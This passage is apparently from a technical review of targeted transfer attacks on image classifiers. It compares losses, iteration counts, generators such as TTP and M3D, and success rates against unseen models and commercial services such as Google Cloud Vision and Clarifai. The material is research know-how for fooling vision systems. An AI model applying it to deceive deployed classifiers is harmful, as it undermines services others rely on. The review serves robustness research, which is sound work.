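Average targeted success rose from 1.6% to 32%. The changes were also larger, at about 30 levels, but a single surrogate had reached no more than 5% with changes of that size. Similarity between the surrogates and the target probably helped. Each ResNet had two other ResNets among its surrogates, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no closely related model among theirs.

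The targeted examples did not always work even on the four surrogates, where success ranged from 63% to 99%, because the loss averages the models' probabilities. If three models are certain of the target and the fourth gives it no probability, the loss is already down to 0.29, so fooling the fourth lowers it only a little further. Attacking several models at once did not help the single-step method, whose targeted success stayed at 0% to 1%.

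Liu and colleagues also sent their examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service with an unknown model and its own set of labels. They judged the returned labels to be close to the target for 2% of the examples built on VGG-16 and 18% of those built on four models.

### What the decision boundaries explain

To see why targeted and untargeted attacks differ, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that five models gave to the altered copies. The copies lay on a plane with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline for every model. An untargeted example only has to leave that region, so an example that leaves it on one model often leaves it on the others.

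Further out, the models disagreed about the labels. Each model's plane contained only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels, which helps explain why a single step, searching along just one line, misses the target even on the surrogate. The small number of labels can't explain why the optimisation-based attack failed on unseen models, because that attack always found the target on the surrogate. The disagreement between models is more relevant to that failure.

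A second plane followed the direction of a targeted example built on the four models other than ResNet-101. The regions for the target label in these four surrogates overlapped closely, and ResNet-101 had a smaller region with about the same centre. This fits the gain from using several surrogates, although the maps cover only one photograph.

The models' gradients were, on average, nearly at right angles to each other (cosine 0.01 to 0.04). Even so, when an untargeted example built on VGG-16 fooled two models, both gave it the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. "Jigsaw puzzle" alone made up 7% to 15% of the labels. A specific label can therefore carry over from one model to another, but in these cases the image and the perturbation determined the label, rather than the attacker choosing it.

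### Momentum, diverse inputs and translation smoothing

Three additions to the iterative gradient-sign method became standard in transfer attacks. In the formulas below, which are for a targeted attack, J is the loss and α is the step size.

The first is momentum, which keeps a running total g of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

g_(i+1) = μ · g_i + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁,  x_(i+1) = x_i − α · sign(g_(i+1))

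The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute values, so every gradient enters the total with the same size. The decay factor μ is often 1, in which case old gradients keep their full weight.

The second is diverse inputs, from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). The attacker randomly resizes and pads the image with a set probability, such as 0.7, before calculating each gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image.

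The third, translation smoothing, comes from *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019). Ideally, the attacker would average the gradients from many slightly shifted copies of the image. Blurring a single gradient with a small kernel gives nearly the same result with much less computation.

Zhao and colleagues tested diverse inputs, momentum and smoothing separately for targeted transfer. Diverse inputs raised success substantially, while momentum and smoothing made little difference. They suggest that momentum only steadies the direction of the attack, and that smoothing applies the same blur every time. The random resizing used for diverse inputs changes at every iteration, which makes it harder for the perturbation to rely on details of one model.

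### The Poincaré and triplet losses

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, attributed the poor transfer of targeted attacks to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds. They argued that old gradients then dominate the momentum, so each step repeats the last, a problem they called "noise curing".

Their remedy was a loss whose gradient grows near the target. It uses the Poincaré distance, which is defined inside a ball of radius 1 and increases without limit towards the surface:

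d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the list of logits, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, and v represents the target as a point just inside the surface.

Li and colleagues also thought that targeted examples stayed too close to the true class, so they added a triplet loss, max(D_t − D_y + γ, 0). D_t measures the angle between the logits and the target label, and D_y measures the angle between the logits and the true label. The loss is zero once the logits are closer to the target than to the true label by at least the margin γ.

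The tests of the losses used 20 iterations, five surrogate models and a sixth model as the victim. With diverse inputs, average targeted success was 29.1% for cross-entropy, 35.9% for the Poincaré loss and 38.0% for the Poincaré and triplet losses combined. Success against robustly trained victims was at most 1.5%. Translation smoothing, with other robustly trained models among the surrogates, raised this to 6.1–13.7% for cross-entropy and 8.4–18.1% for the combined loss.

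### More iterations and the logit loss

Zhao and colleagues proposed a simpler loss, −z_t, which raises the target's logit and ignores the others. Its derivative with respect to that logit is always −1. They compared it with the two earlier losses on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, each with an assigned target. Every attack used momentum, diverse inputs and smoothing, with a budget of 16 levels and steps of 2. The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded after 20, 100 and 300 iterations.

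| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
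| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| Inception v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

Earlier studies had usually stopped after 20 iterations or fewer, which is enough for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks benefit from more iterations, but how much depends on the loss. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, increasing the iterations from 20 to 300 with cross-entropy raised targeted success by 16 points. Switching to the logit loss at 20 iterations added only 2 points, while making both changes added 46. Early stopping was only part of the problem, since cross-entropy had made most of its gains by iteration 100.

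With steps of 2 levels, a pixel can reach the limit of 16 after eight steps. The extra iterations do not make the perturbation any larger and can only change which pixels go up and which go down.

The choice of surrogate matters as much as the choice of loss. The logit attack succeeded against DenseNet-121 on 72.5% of images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but on only 13.2% with VGG-16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the skip connections in ResNet and DenseNet, which pass features directly to later layers, help perturbations transfer.

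Stopping attacks early can also reverse their ranking. Li and colleagues had found that the Poincaré and triplet loss outperformed cross-entropy. When the surrogates included close relatives of the victim, this held after 20 iterations, with a success rate of 56.8% against 51.6%. After 100 iterations, cross-entropy was ahead, with 87.7% against 84.4%, and the logit loss reached 88.1%.

### Targets that the model considers unlikely

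Zhao and colleagues also ranked the 1,000 classes by their predicted likelihood for the original image and chose targets from the second most likely to the least likely.

| Target's rank | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
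| 1,000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy was the best of the three losses when the target was the second-ranked class, which is often where an untargeted attack would end up. But it succeeded less than half as often as the logit loss when the target was the lowest-ranked class. Testing only easy targets would therefore favour cross-entropy, even though the logit loss works better on hard ones.

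Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, repeated this experiment with attacks made on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121. Their figures for the logit loss are within two percentage points of Zhao and colleagues', but those for cross-entropy are much lower, at 23.7% for the 500th class and 7.0% for the last. Zhao and colleagues' cross-entropy figures are more plausible, because a random target ranks around 500th on average and both groups measured about 43% for cross-entropy with the assigned targets.

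Zhao and colleagues tested attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. They counted a targeted success if the target appeared anywhere in the list of returned labels, and an untargeted success if the true label disappeared from the list. Replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss raised targeted successes from 7 to 18 out of 100 images, while untargeted successes stayed at 51.

### Testing the vanishing-gradient explanation

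Zhao and colleagues accept that cross-entropy fails because its gradient vanishes, and they attribute the logit loss's success to its constant gradient. This explanation conflicts with how the attacks update the image, since gradient-sign methods use only the gradient's sign, not its size. Momentum, in the form given above, also divides each gradient by its size before adding it to the total. A shrinking gradient alone should therefore not slow the attack.

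Li and colleagues objected that the division gives weak and strong gradients equal influence. They also found that successive steps remained very similar despite it, but with a decay factor of 1, this happens whatever the loss. By step 20, the newest gradient is one of 20 equal contributions to the total. Even if all 20 were at right angles to one another, the cosine between the old total and the new one would be 0.97. High similarity is therefore not evidence against cross-entropy in particular.

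The algorithm that Li and colleagues give for their own attack leaves out the division, so larger gradients count for more. If gradients shrink from 1 to 0.01, for example, it takes a hundred late ones to match one early one.

To see what remains when size plays no part, the cross-entropy gradient can be written as

∇(−log p_t) = −(1 − p_t) · (∇z_t − Σ q_i · ∇z_i)

The sum runs over all classes except the target, and q_i = p_i / (1 − p_t) is class i's share of the probability not assigned to the target, so the shares add up to 1. The factor 1 − p_t shrinks as p_t grows, but taking the sign of the gradient removes it. The gradient still differs in direction from that of the logit loss, −∇z_t, because cross-entropy also pushes down the competing classes.

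The derivatives below are for the earlier example, with logits of 1 for cat, 2 for dog and 9 for the target, truck. Each is divided by the size of the truck's derivative.

| Loss | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.27 | 0.73 | −1 |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −1 |
| Logit | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Under cross-entropy loss, much of each step goes to lowering the surrogate's score for the target label's strongest competitor. The victim model may have a different strongest competitor, in which case that part of the step does little for transfer.

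Two of Zhao and colleagues' results support an explanation based on gradient direction. The derivatives of the Carlini-Wagner margin loss do not shrink until the loss reaches its floor, yet this loss transferred consistently worse than the logit loss, even without a floor. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the margin loss suppressing other classes, which is an argument about direction, but they do not apply that argument to cross-entropy.

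The second result comes from images that started as random noise, with no limit on the perturbation and no momentum, so each step depended only on the sign of the current gradient. Cross-entropy still succeeded less often than the logit loss, with 69.3% against 84.1% on DenseNet-121 and 54.1% against 74.2% on VGG-16. Rounding might explain part of this gap, because the target's probability can come very close to 1 when the perturbation has no limit.

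With sign updates, the step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. This undermines both the argument about vanishing gradients and Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the Poincaré loss's growing gradient makes the steps too large and causes the attack to overshoot. Zhao and colleagues also found that changing the step size made little difference to any of the three losses.

### The logit-margin account

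Weng and colleagues proposed that targeted transfer to an unseen model depends on how far the target's logit leads those of the other classes. They followed 50 examples on ResNet-50 and found that with cross-entropy the lead levelled off at about 10 after a few iterations. With the logit loss it kept growing, and the target's logit rose above 150, compared with a peak of about 30 for cross-entropy. A large lead on the surrogate could keep the target class ahead on the unseen model despite differences between the two.

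To keep the lead growing, they divided all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before calculating cross-entropy. This makes the model look less certain and spreads the shares q_i more evenly over the competitors. With 1,000 classes and a very large T, the pushes on the competitors nearly cancel out, because the classifier's weights for all the classes add up to almost zero. The remaining push is in the same direction as that of the logit loss. The table gives targeted success in per cent after 300 iterations.

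| T | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 42.7 | 29.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 67.7 | 53.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 13.9 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 62.4 | 13.9 |

At T = 100 the results are almost identical to those of the logit loss, although the gradient is about a hundred times smaller. Weng and colleagues explain this by noting that the attack uses only the gradient's sign. By the same reasoning, the shrinking factor 1 − p_t cannot directly cause cross-entropy's problem, but they still describe that problem as a vanishing gradient.

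The direction of the gradient does not explain everything either. For a fixed T, lowering cross-entropy always means raising a smoothed version of the target's lead. If the gradient's size played no part, ordinary cross-entropy should have kept raising the lead for as long as the pixel budget allowed, and the runs with T = 5 show that a much larger lead was possible within that budget. Nor does direction explain why success is so low at T = 0.5. At still lower temperatures, the gradient of cross-entropy points in the same direction as that of the margin loss, which Zhao and colleagues describe as weaker than cross-entropy only early in the attack.

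The gradient's size may therefore have mattered in practice, despite the published formulas. The code may add gradients to the momentum without dividing them first, as in Li and colleagues' algorithm. Rounding could also be a cause. In single-precision arithmetic, the target's probability becomes exactly 1 once its lead reaches about 17, and the gradient then stops pushing the target's logit up. An average lead of about 10 is too small for this, but T = 0.5 doubles it to 20. Running cross-entropy with and without the division, in higher precision, would separate these causes from the effect of direction, but neither group reports such a test.

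The best temperature also depends on the surrogate. Weng and colleagues found that shallower networks of the same type usually needed a higher temperature. To avoid choosing it by hand, they divided the logits by the gap between the two highest. Once the target ranks first, its scaled logit is always 1 above the next highest, so its probability can't exceed 73%. With either ResNet-50 or VGG-16 as the surrogate, this did slightly better than the logit loss.

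Another version reduces only the angle between the image's features and the classifier's weights for the target, ignoring the lengths of both vectors. Combined with T = 5, it succeeded 82.4% of the time when attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with about 77% to 78% for either method alone. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, the same combination succeeded only 2.3% of the time, and Weng and colleagues could not explain the failure.

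The margin loss is also a problem for this account, because it directly raises the target's lead over its strongest competitor but still transfers worse than the logit loss. The lead over many classes may matter more than the lead over one. A large lead may also be mostly a side effect of a perturbation that contains features of the target class.

### Perturbations that resemble the target class

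When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, the resulting images showed recognisable traits of the target class, which is evidence for the role of such features. They then used a plain grey image to build one perturbation for each class and added each one to all 1,000 photographs. On VGG-16, which they had also used to build the perturbations, the photographs received the target label 65.9% of the time with the logit loss and 20.1% with cross-entropy. On ResNet-50 the rates were 22.8% and 9.2%. The logit loss evidently produced patterns that depended less on the original image.

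*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that optimises a perturbation to work in different parts of the same image, which favours patterns that depend less on the photograph. At each iteration, the attack processes both the whole image and a smaller region of it, and rewards similarity between their features as well as progress towards the target. Self-universality raised average targeted success by 6% when added to a method that varies the input by placing the image on three-dimensional objects.

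The gain was smaller with the logit loss. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* attributes this to the logit loss being able to grow without limit, unlike the similarity term. A more precise reason is that the logit loss's gradient doesn't shrink as the attack succeeds, while cross-entropy's does, which leaves the similarity term more influence. Gradient size matters even with sign updates because the attack adds the two gradients before taking the sign.

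*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) argues that earlier attacks failed because they overfitted to the surrogate and lacked information about what the target class looks like. Byun and colleagues, writing in the same year, attribute poor targeted transfer to large differences between models' decision boundaries. Their method, Clean Feature Mixup, addresses overfitting by randomly mixing stored features of unaltered images into the surrogate's layers during the attack. A perturbation that relies on a narrow set of features then tends to fail, so the optimiser has to find others.

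Vanishing gradients remain a common explanation, and Weng, Luo and Li (2024) repeat it. Fine-tuning methods take a finished adversarial example and adjust it for a few more iterations, using features from one of the surrogate's middle layers instead of its final output. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* also averages the images produced during fine-tuning. Its premise is that fine-tuning tends to circle the edge of a low-loss region, so the average lies nearer the middle and should depend less on the exact surrogate.

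The table gives targeted success in per cent for examples that started from cross-entropy. The middle column covers two earlier fine-tuning methods.

| Surrogate → victim | No fine-tuning | Earlier fine-tuning | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 44.9 | 61.9 and 60.4 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 30.5 | 41.1 and 49.3 | 60.2 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 3.9 | 9.8 and 9.0 | 13.6 |
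| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 19.0 | 36.2 and 45.3 | 50.7 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 11.3 | 27.6 and 34.8 | 50.3 |

Cross-entropy examples fine-tuned at the feature level reached 50.3% targeted success from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, well above the 38.7% that Zhao and colleagues measured for the logit loss without fine-tuning. Cross-entropy alone scored about 11% in both experiments, so the starting points are comparable. Fine-tuning improved logit-loss examples less, by about ten points from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. An attacker can largely correct the weaknesses of cross-entropy by fine-tuning the examples at the feature level afterwards.

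Zeng and colleagues, who published the Everywhere Attack in 2025, attribute failed transfer to models attending to different parts of an image. If the evidence for the target label is in one part and the victim model relies on another, the label does not transfer. The attack therefore divides the image into blocks and optimises for the target in every block as well as in the whole image. Like self-universality, it can be added to other attacks, including those that use the logit loss.

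## Generators trained on class scores and on target-class images

An attacker can also train a generator against a surrogate model and use the generated images to attack a different model. The first ImageNet generators almost always produced the chosen label on the surrogate, but did so much less often on other models. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, attributed this gap to the training signal and trained their own generator, TTP, to match the surrogate's outputs for real photographs of the target class. TTP nearly tripled targeted transfer from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, but later experiments suggest that the photographs were not the main reason.

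### GAP and CDA

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) introduced GAP, the one-target generator that GAP++ later extended. The generator outputs a perturbation, which is scaled down to the budget by a fixed rule and then added to the image. Training lowers log(−log p_t), the logarithm of the cross-entropy for the target, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. The outer logarithm changes the size of the gradient but not its direction.

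With full access to Inception v3, a budget of 10 levels and ten random targets, GAP made the model predict the target class for 89.1% of images. A single perturbation added to every image succeeded for 52.0% and contained patterns that looked like the target class. Adding a discriminator's loss when training GAP's single perturbations worsened the results, whereas the discriminator raised success in AdvGAN's ablation. Poursaeed and colleagues measured GAP's transfer only for untargeted attacks.

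CDA comes from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019). For untargeted attacks, its loss uses the difference between the logits of the altered and the original image, so it rewards a fall in the true class's score from its starting value. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, this raised the share of images whose label changed on DenseNet-121 from 66.45% to 75.21%. For targeted attacks, the printed loss is

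−log p_t(x') − log p_y(x)

The second term depends only on the original image and a fixed classifier, so the generator can't affect it. What remains is ordinary cross-entropy.

CDA had a much higher success rate in untargeted attacks than in targeted ones. A generator trained on VGG-19 changed ResNet-152's label for 53.02% of images with a budget of 10 levels. When Naseer and colleagues later used CDA for targeted attacks, the success rate from a VGG-19 to ResNet-152 was 5.73%, even with a larger budget of 16 levels.

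### The class-boundary explanation

According to Naseer and colleagues, a generator trained on class scores learns the class boundaries of one classifier, the surrogate. Other classifiers have different boundaries, so the victim may not assign an image to the target class even when the surrogate does.

For example, suppose the surrogate labels an image "truck" when some feature s exceeds 2, and the victim does so when s exceeds 3. A generator trained on the surrogate's scores might produce images with s at 2.5, which would fool only the surrogate. If real photographs of trucks have s around 5, a generator trained to match them would produce images that fool both models. A generator trained without photographs could also fool both if it kept raising the surrogate's truck score long after the label had changed.

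The explanation also fits the better transfer of untargeted attacks, since the regions that Liu and colleagues mapped for the correct label matched closely across models.

### How TTP trains its generator

Each training step has five parts:

1. Take a batch of ordinary images and a batch of photographs of the target class. Make a copy of each ordinary image with random changes, such as rotation, cropping, flipping or different colours.
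2. Run the images and the copies through the generator. Smooth its output with a 3 by 3 blur, then clip every value to within the budget of the image or copy it came from.
3. Run the altered images, the altered copies and the target photographs through the surrogate, whose weights stay fixed.
4. Calculate a matching loss between the surrogate's outputs for the altered images and for the photographs. Do the same for the altered copies.
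5. Add a neighbourhood loss, and update the generator to lower the total.

If p is the list of probabilities for an altered image and q the list for a target photograph, the matching loss is

L = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i) + Σ q_i · log(q_i / p_i)

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two lists are the same. The divergence from p to q generally differs from the one from q to p, so TTP adds both.

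TTP computes its neighbourhood loss from two tables of similarities. The first records how similar the surrogate's output for each altered image is to its output for each altered copy in the batch, and the second does the same for the target photographs. TTP turns each row into probabilities with a softmax, then compares the tables using KL divergence in both directions. Minimising this loss should make the altered images resemble one another in the way the photographs do.

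Cross-entropy always falls as the target class's probability rises, but the matching loss can rise again. Suppose the surrogate gives a real photograph of a truck 95% for truck, 4% for dog and 1% for cat. The matching loss is lowest when the adversarial image gets the same probabilities, which put the truck's logit about 3.2 above the dog's, and it rises if that lead grows further. This penalty on a larger lead is hard to reconcile with the finding of Weng and colleagues that attacks transfer better when they keep increasing the target's lead.

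When the surrogate is an ordinary classifier, TTP still trains on class scores, because the outputs it matches are the 1,000 class probabilities. Apart from a constant, the second sum in L is cross-entropy with the photograph's probabilities in place of a single label. Because TTP pairs images and photographs at random, the matching loss is lowest when every altered image produces the same output. Only the neighbourhood loss can encourage the variety found among real photographs.

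The surrogate doesn't have to be a classifier. Naseer and colleagues also trained TTP on features from MoCo, a network trained on unlabelled images, and this version transferred better than GAP and CDA did with a classifier. This is good evidence that a generator can learn to target a class without learning any class boundaries, but weaker evidence that training on class boundaries made the older generators fail.

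### Transfer to unseen models

The main test used ten target classes, a budget of 16 levels and 49,950 ImageNet validation images per target. The table gives targeted success rates, and the first column of figures shows the rate on the surrogate itself. The last row uses four VGG networks, four DenseNets or four ResNets as surrogates, depending on the column.

| Attack | VGG-19 itself | VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 |
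|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.67% | 0.31% | 1.78% | 1.38% |
| Diverse inputs | 99.38% | 3.10% | 9.06% | 15.47% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 99.40% | 4.61% | 11.21% | 19.43% |
| GAP | 98.23% | 16.19% | 47.85% | 71.72% |
| CDA | 98.30% | 16.26% | 54.28% | 73.57% |
| TTP, trained on paintings | 97.38% | 45.53% | 71.35% | 84.76% |
| TTP, trained on ImageNet | 98.54% | 45.77% | 68.72% | 81.64% |
| TTP, four surrogates | 97.34% | 71.41% | 88.81% | 94.39% |

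Every attack in the table succeeds on VGG-19 more than 95% of the time, so success rates on the surrogate are almost useless for predicting targeted transfer. TTP beats CDA by 29.5 percentage points when VGG-19 is the surrogate, but by only 8.1 when attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, where the older generators already did well. TTP did about as well when trained on paintings as on ImageNet photographs, though it needed photographs of the target class in both cases.

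The figures for the iterative attacks understate what such attacks can do. Zhao, Liu and Larson measured a 42.6% success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 for plain cross-entropy with 300 iterations and all three standard additions, compared with 15.47% for diverse inputs here.

Testing on ten targets also overstated how well the older generators perform. When Naseer and colleagues used 100 targets, CDA's success rate for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 fell from 73.57% to 60.34%, while TTP's fell only from 81.64% to 77.48%.

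The protection that training on adversarial examples gave against TTP depended on the size of the changes used in training. Against a ResNet-50 trained to resist L2 changes of up to 0.1, TTP still reached the target on 45.40% of images. With training changes of up to 0.5, the rate fell to 1.99%. It was 0.56% against a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to one level per pixel value, although TTP could change each value by up to 16 levels. Using four ResNets as surrogates raised these three rates to 74.95%, 7.62% and 1.24%.

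### What the ablations support

TTP differs from GAP and CDA in several ways besides its loss, so its higher scores alone can't confirm the class-boundary explanation. In their ablation, Naseer and colleagues added TTP's parts one at a time and attacked a VGG-16 trained on stylised images, which are ImageNet photographs repainted so that texture is a poor guide to the class. With the matching loss alone, TTP had more than twice the success rate of GAP and CDA. This result most directly supports their explanation, although the rates were low. Adding augmented copies brought another large gain, and adding the neighbourhood loss brought a smaller one.

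Leaving out the augmentations lowered TTP's average success on an ordinary VGG-16 from 78.8% to 63.5%. CDA achieved about the same (64.58%) on VGG-19, a similar network on which the full TTP scored 78.15%. Without augmentation, TTP may therefore have had little advantage over CDA on ordinary models. Augmentation helped some targets much more than others, raising success from 43.9% to 94.9% for hippopotamus but only from 56.5% to 56.7% for grey owl.

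Weng and colleagues tested the loss separately by retraining TTP's generator with plain cross-entropy and the other settings unchanged. They also tried cross-entropy with the logits divided by 5. The averages below cover four models that were not used to train the generators, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Generator | Uses target-class photographs | Average targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | No | 64.2% |
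| CDA | No | 69.4% |
| Cross-entropy with TTP's other settings | No | 76.0% |
| TTP | Yes | 79.7% |
| Cross-entropy with logits divided by 5 | No | 90.2% |

TTP leads GAP by 15 points, and about 12 of those points remain when plain cross-entropy replaces the matching and neighbourhood losses, so most of the lead came from the other settings. Dividing the logits by 5 then added 14 points, without any photographs of the target class. Class scores from a single surrogate can evidently train a generator that transfers well, so the class-boundary explanation is at best a small part of the answer.

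A shrinking gradient is a more plausible cause here than in iterative attacks, because generator training does not reduce each gradient to its sign. In the earlier example with logits of 1, 2 and 9, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit was only −0.0012. Dividing the logits by 5 makes it about −0.062, which is 50 times larger in magnitude. The Adam optimiser evens out the overall size of the updates, but not how much each image in a batch contributes to them. With plain cross-entropy, images that the surrogate already classifies as the target therefore hardly improve further.

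### TTP against the logit attack

Zhao, Liu and Larson argued that a trained generator was unnecessary. They compared TTP with their logit attack, which raises the target's logit separately for each image over 300 iterations. They used the same ten targets, with either ResNet-50 or four ResNets as the surrogate. Each cell in the table gives TTP's success rate, then the logit attack's.

| Surrogate → victim | Budget of 16 | Budget of 8 |
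|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 79.6% / 75.9% | 37.5% / 44.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 78.6% / 72.5% | 46.7% / 46.8% |
| Four ResNets → DenseNet-121 | 92.9% / 99.4% | 63.2% / 92.6% |
| Four ResNets → VGG-16 | 89.6% / 97.7% | 66.2% / 87.0% |

With one surrogate and the larger perturbation budget, TTP outperforms the logit attack by 4 to 6 percentage points. With one surrogate and a budget of 8, the logit attack leads by 7 points on DenseNet-121 and the two are tied on VGG-16. The logit attack also leads with four surrogates, and its margin is 21 to 29 points when the budget is also small. The claim that the logit attack outperforms the resource-intensive methods therefore holds in some of these settings, but not in the one TTP was designed for.

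Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that TTP needs a large budget because it draws recognisable patterns of the target class, which smaller changes can't show as clearly. They also think it gains less from extra surrogates because it already learns good target features from one. Training could be another reason TTP does worse at the small budget, since a generator trained for 16 levels and then clipped to 8 would be at a disadvantage. The comparison is fair only if TTP was retrained for the smaller budget.

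The choice of targets probably matters less for this comparison. With targets assigned from all 1,000 classes, the logit attack succeeded 72.5% of the time when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, slightly below its 75.9% on the ten targets. TTP's success rate fell similarly from 10 targets to 100. Neither group compared the two attacks on the classes the model ranked lowest for each image, where the logit attack is weakest.

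TTP's advantage is much larger with a VGG surrogate. The logit attack succeeded on DenseNet-121 13.2% of the time with examples made on VGG-16, while TTP succeeded 45.77% of the time from VGG-19. Some other iterative attacks transfer better from VGG-16. Weng and colleagues combined the logit loss with a method that places the image on three-dimensional objects at each iteration, and measured 71.1% success on DenseNet-121. Replacing the logit loss with cross-entropy on logits divided by 5 raised this to 79.5%.

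TTP is also much harder to prepare for an arbitrary label, because it needs a new generator for every combination of surrogate and target class (*Everywhere Attack*, 2025).

### M3D and overfitting to one surrogate

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, traced poor transfer to differences between models. Their method, M3D, starts from a bound on the share of altered images that fail to get the target label:

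failure on the victim ≤ failure on the surrogate + largest disagreement between any two accurate models + a minor term

Suppose the surrogate classifies 97 of 100 altered images as the target class, and any two accurate models label at most 15 of them differently. If the victim does not classify an image as the target class, either the surrogate doesn't either or the two models label it differently. The victim can therefore miss the target class on at most 3 + 15 = 18 images.

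Disagreement between the surrogate and the victim harms targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. If the surrogate labels an altered cat "truck", the target class, and the victim labels it "dog", the attack has failed as a targeted attack on the victim but succeeded as an untargeted one. An untargeted attack fails only when the victim still gives the correct label.

In practice, the bound guarantees very little because the largest disagreement is taken over all accurate classifiers and could be large enough for the attack to fail completely on the victim model. M3D estimates it with only two networks of the same architecture, which can reveal a large disagreement but can't rule out a larger one between other models.

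M3D calls these two networks discriminators, but both are ordinary classifiers that serve as surrogates. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Update the generator so that both classifiers give the altered images the target label and their outputs differ as little as possible.
2. Update the classifiers so that their outputs for the altered images differ as much as possible, while both still label unaltered images correctly.

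M3D's generator has to keep fooling surrogates that change in response to it, as AdvGAN's did when AdvGAN kept updating its copy of the victim model. But M3D needs neither queries to the victim nor a separate set of target-class photographs to match.

M3D had higher targeted success than TTP on every ordinary victim model. With attacks transferred from VGG-19, M3D reached 79.46% on DenseNet-121, compared with 45.77% for TTP, and 68.41% on ResNet-152, compared with 27.18%. Both generators caused similar rates of misclassification, so comparing only untargeted success would have missed almost all of M3D's advantage.

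DenseNet-121 also assigned the target label to M3D's perturbations more often than to TTP's when Zhao, Chu and colleagues scaled the perturbations and fed them in without the photographs. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the rates were 53.73% for M3D and 33.96% for TTP.

On Google Cloud Vision, M3D succeeded on 23% to 61% of images, depending on the target, and TTP on 0% to 26%. The highest figure was for the target "bulldog", but the test accepted "dog" as a match. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so some photographs may have counted as successes before any attack.

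To find out where the gain came from, Zhao, Chu and colleagues retrained the generator with simpler sets of surrogates, all starting from ResNet-50. The last column is for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images.

| Training | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | Stylised ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed surrogate | 71.26% | 81.73% | 78.36% | 24.18% |
| Two trainable surrogates, disagreement ignored | 76.86% | 85.07% | 79.51% | 31.48% |
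| Full M3D | 92.41% | 94.39% | 93.85% | 65.36% |
| TTP, for comparison | 78.15% | 81.64% | 80.56% | 30.17% |

The version with one fixed surrogate, trained only on class scores, already matched TTP on DenseNet-121. It also scored far above GAP on the stylised model, where GAP reached 12.96%. These results agree with those from the retraining by Weng and colleagues, and again suggest that GAP did poorly largely because of how it was trained.

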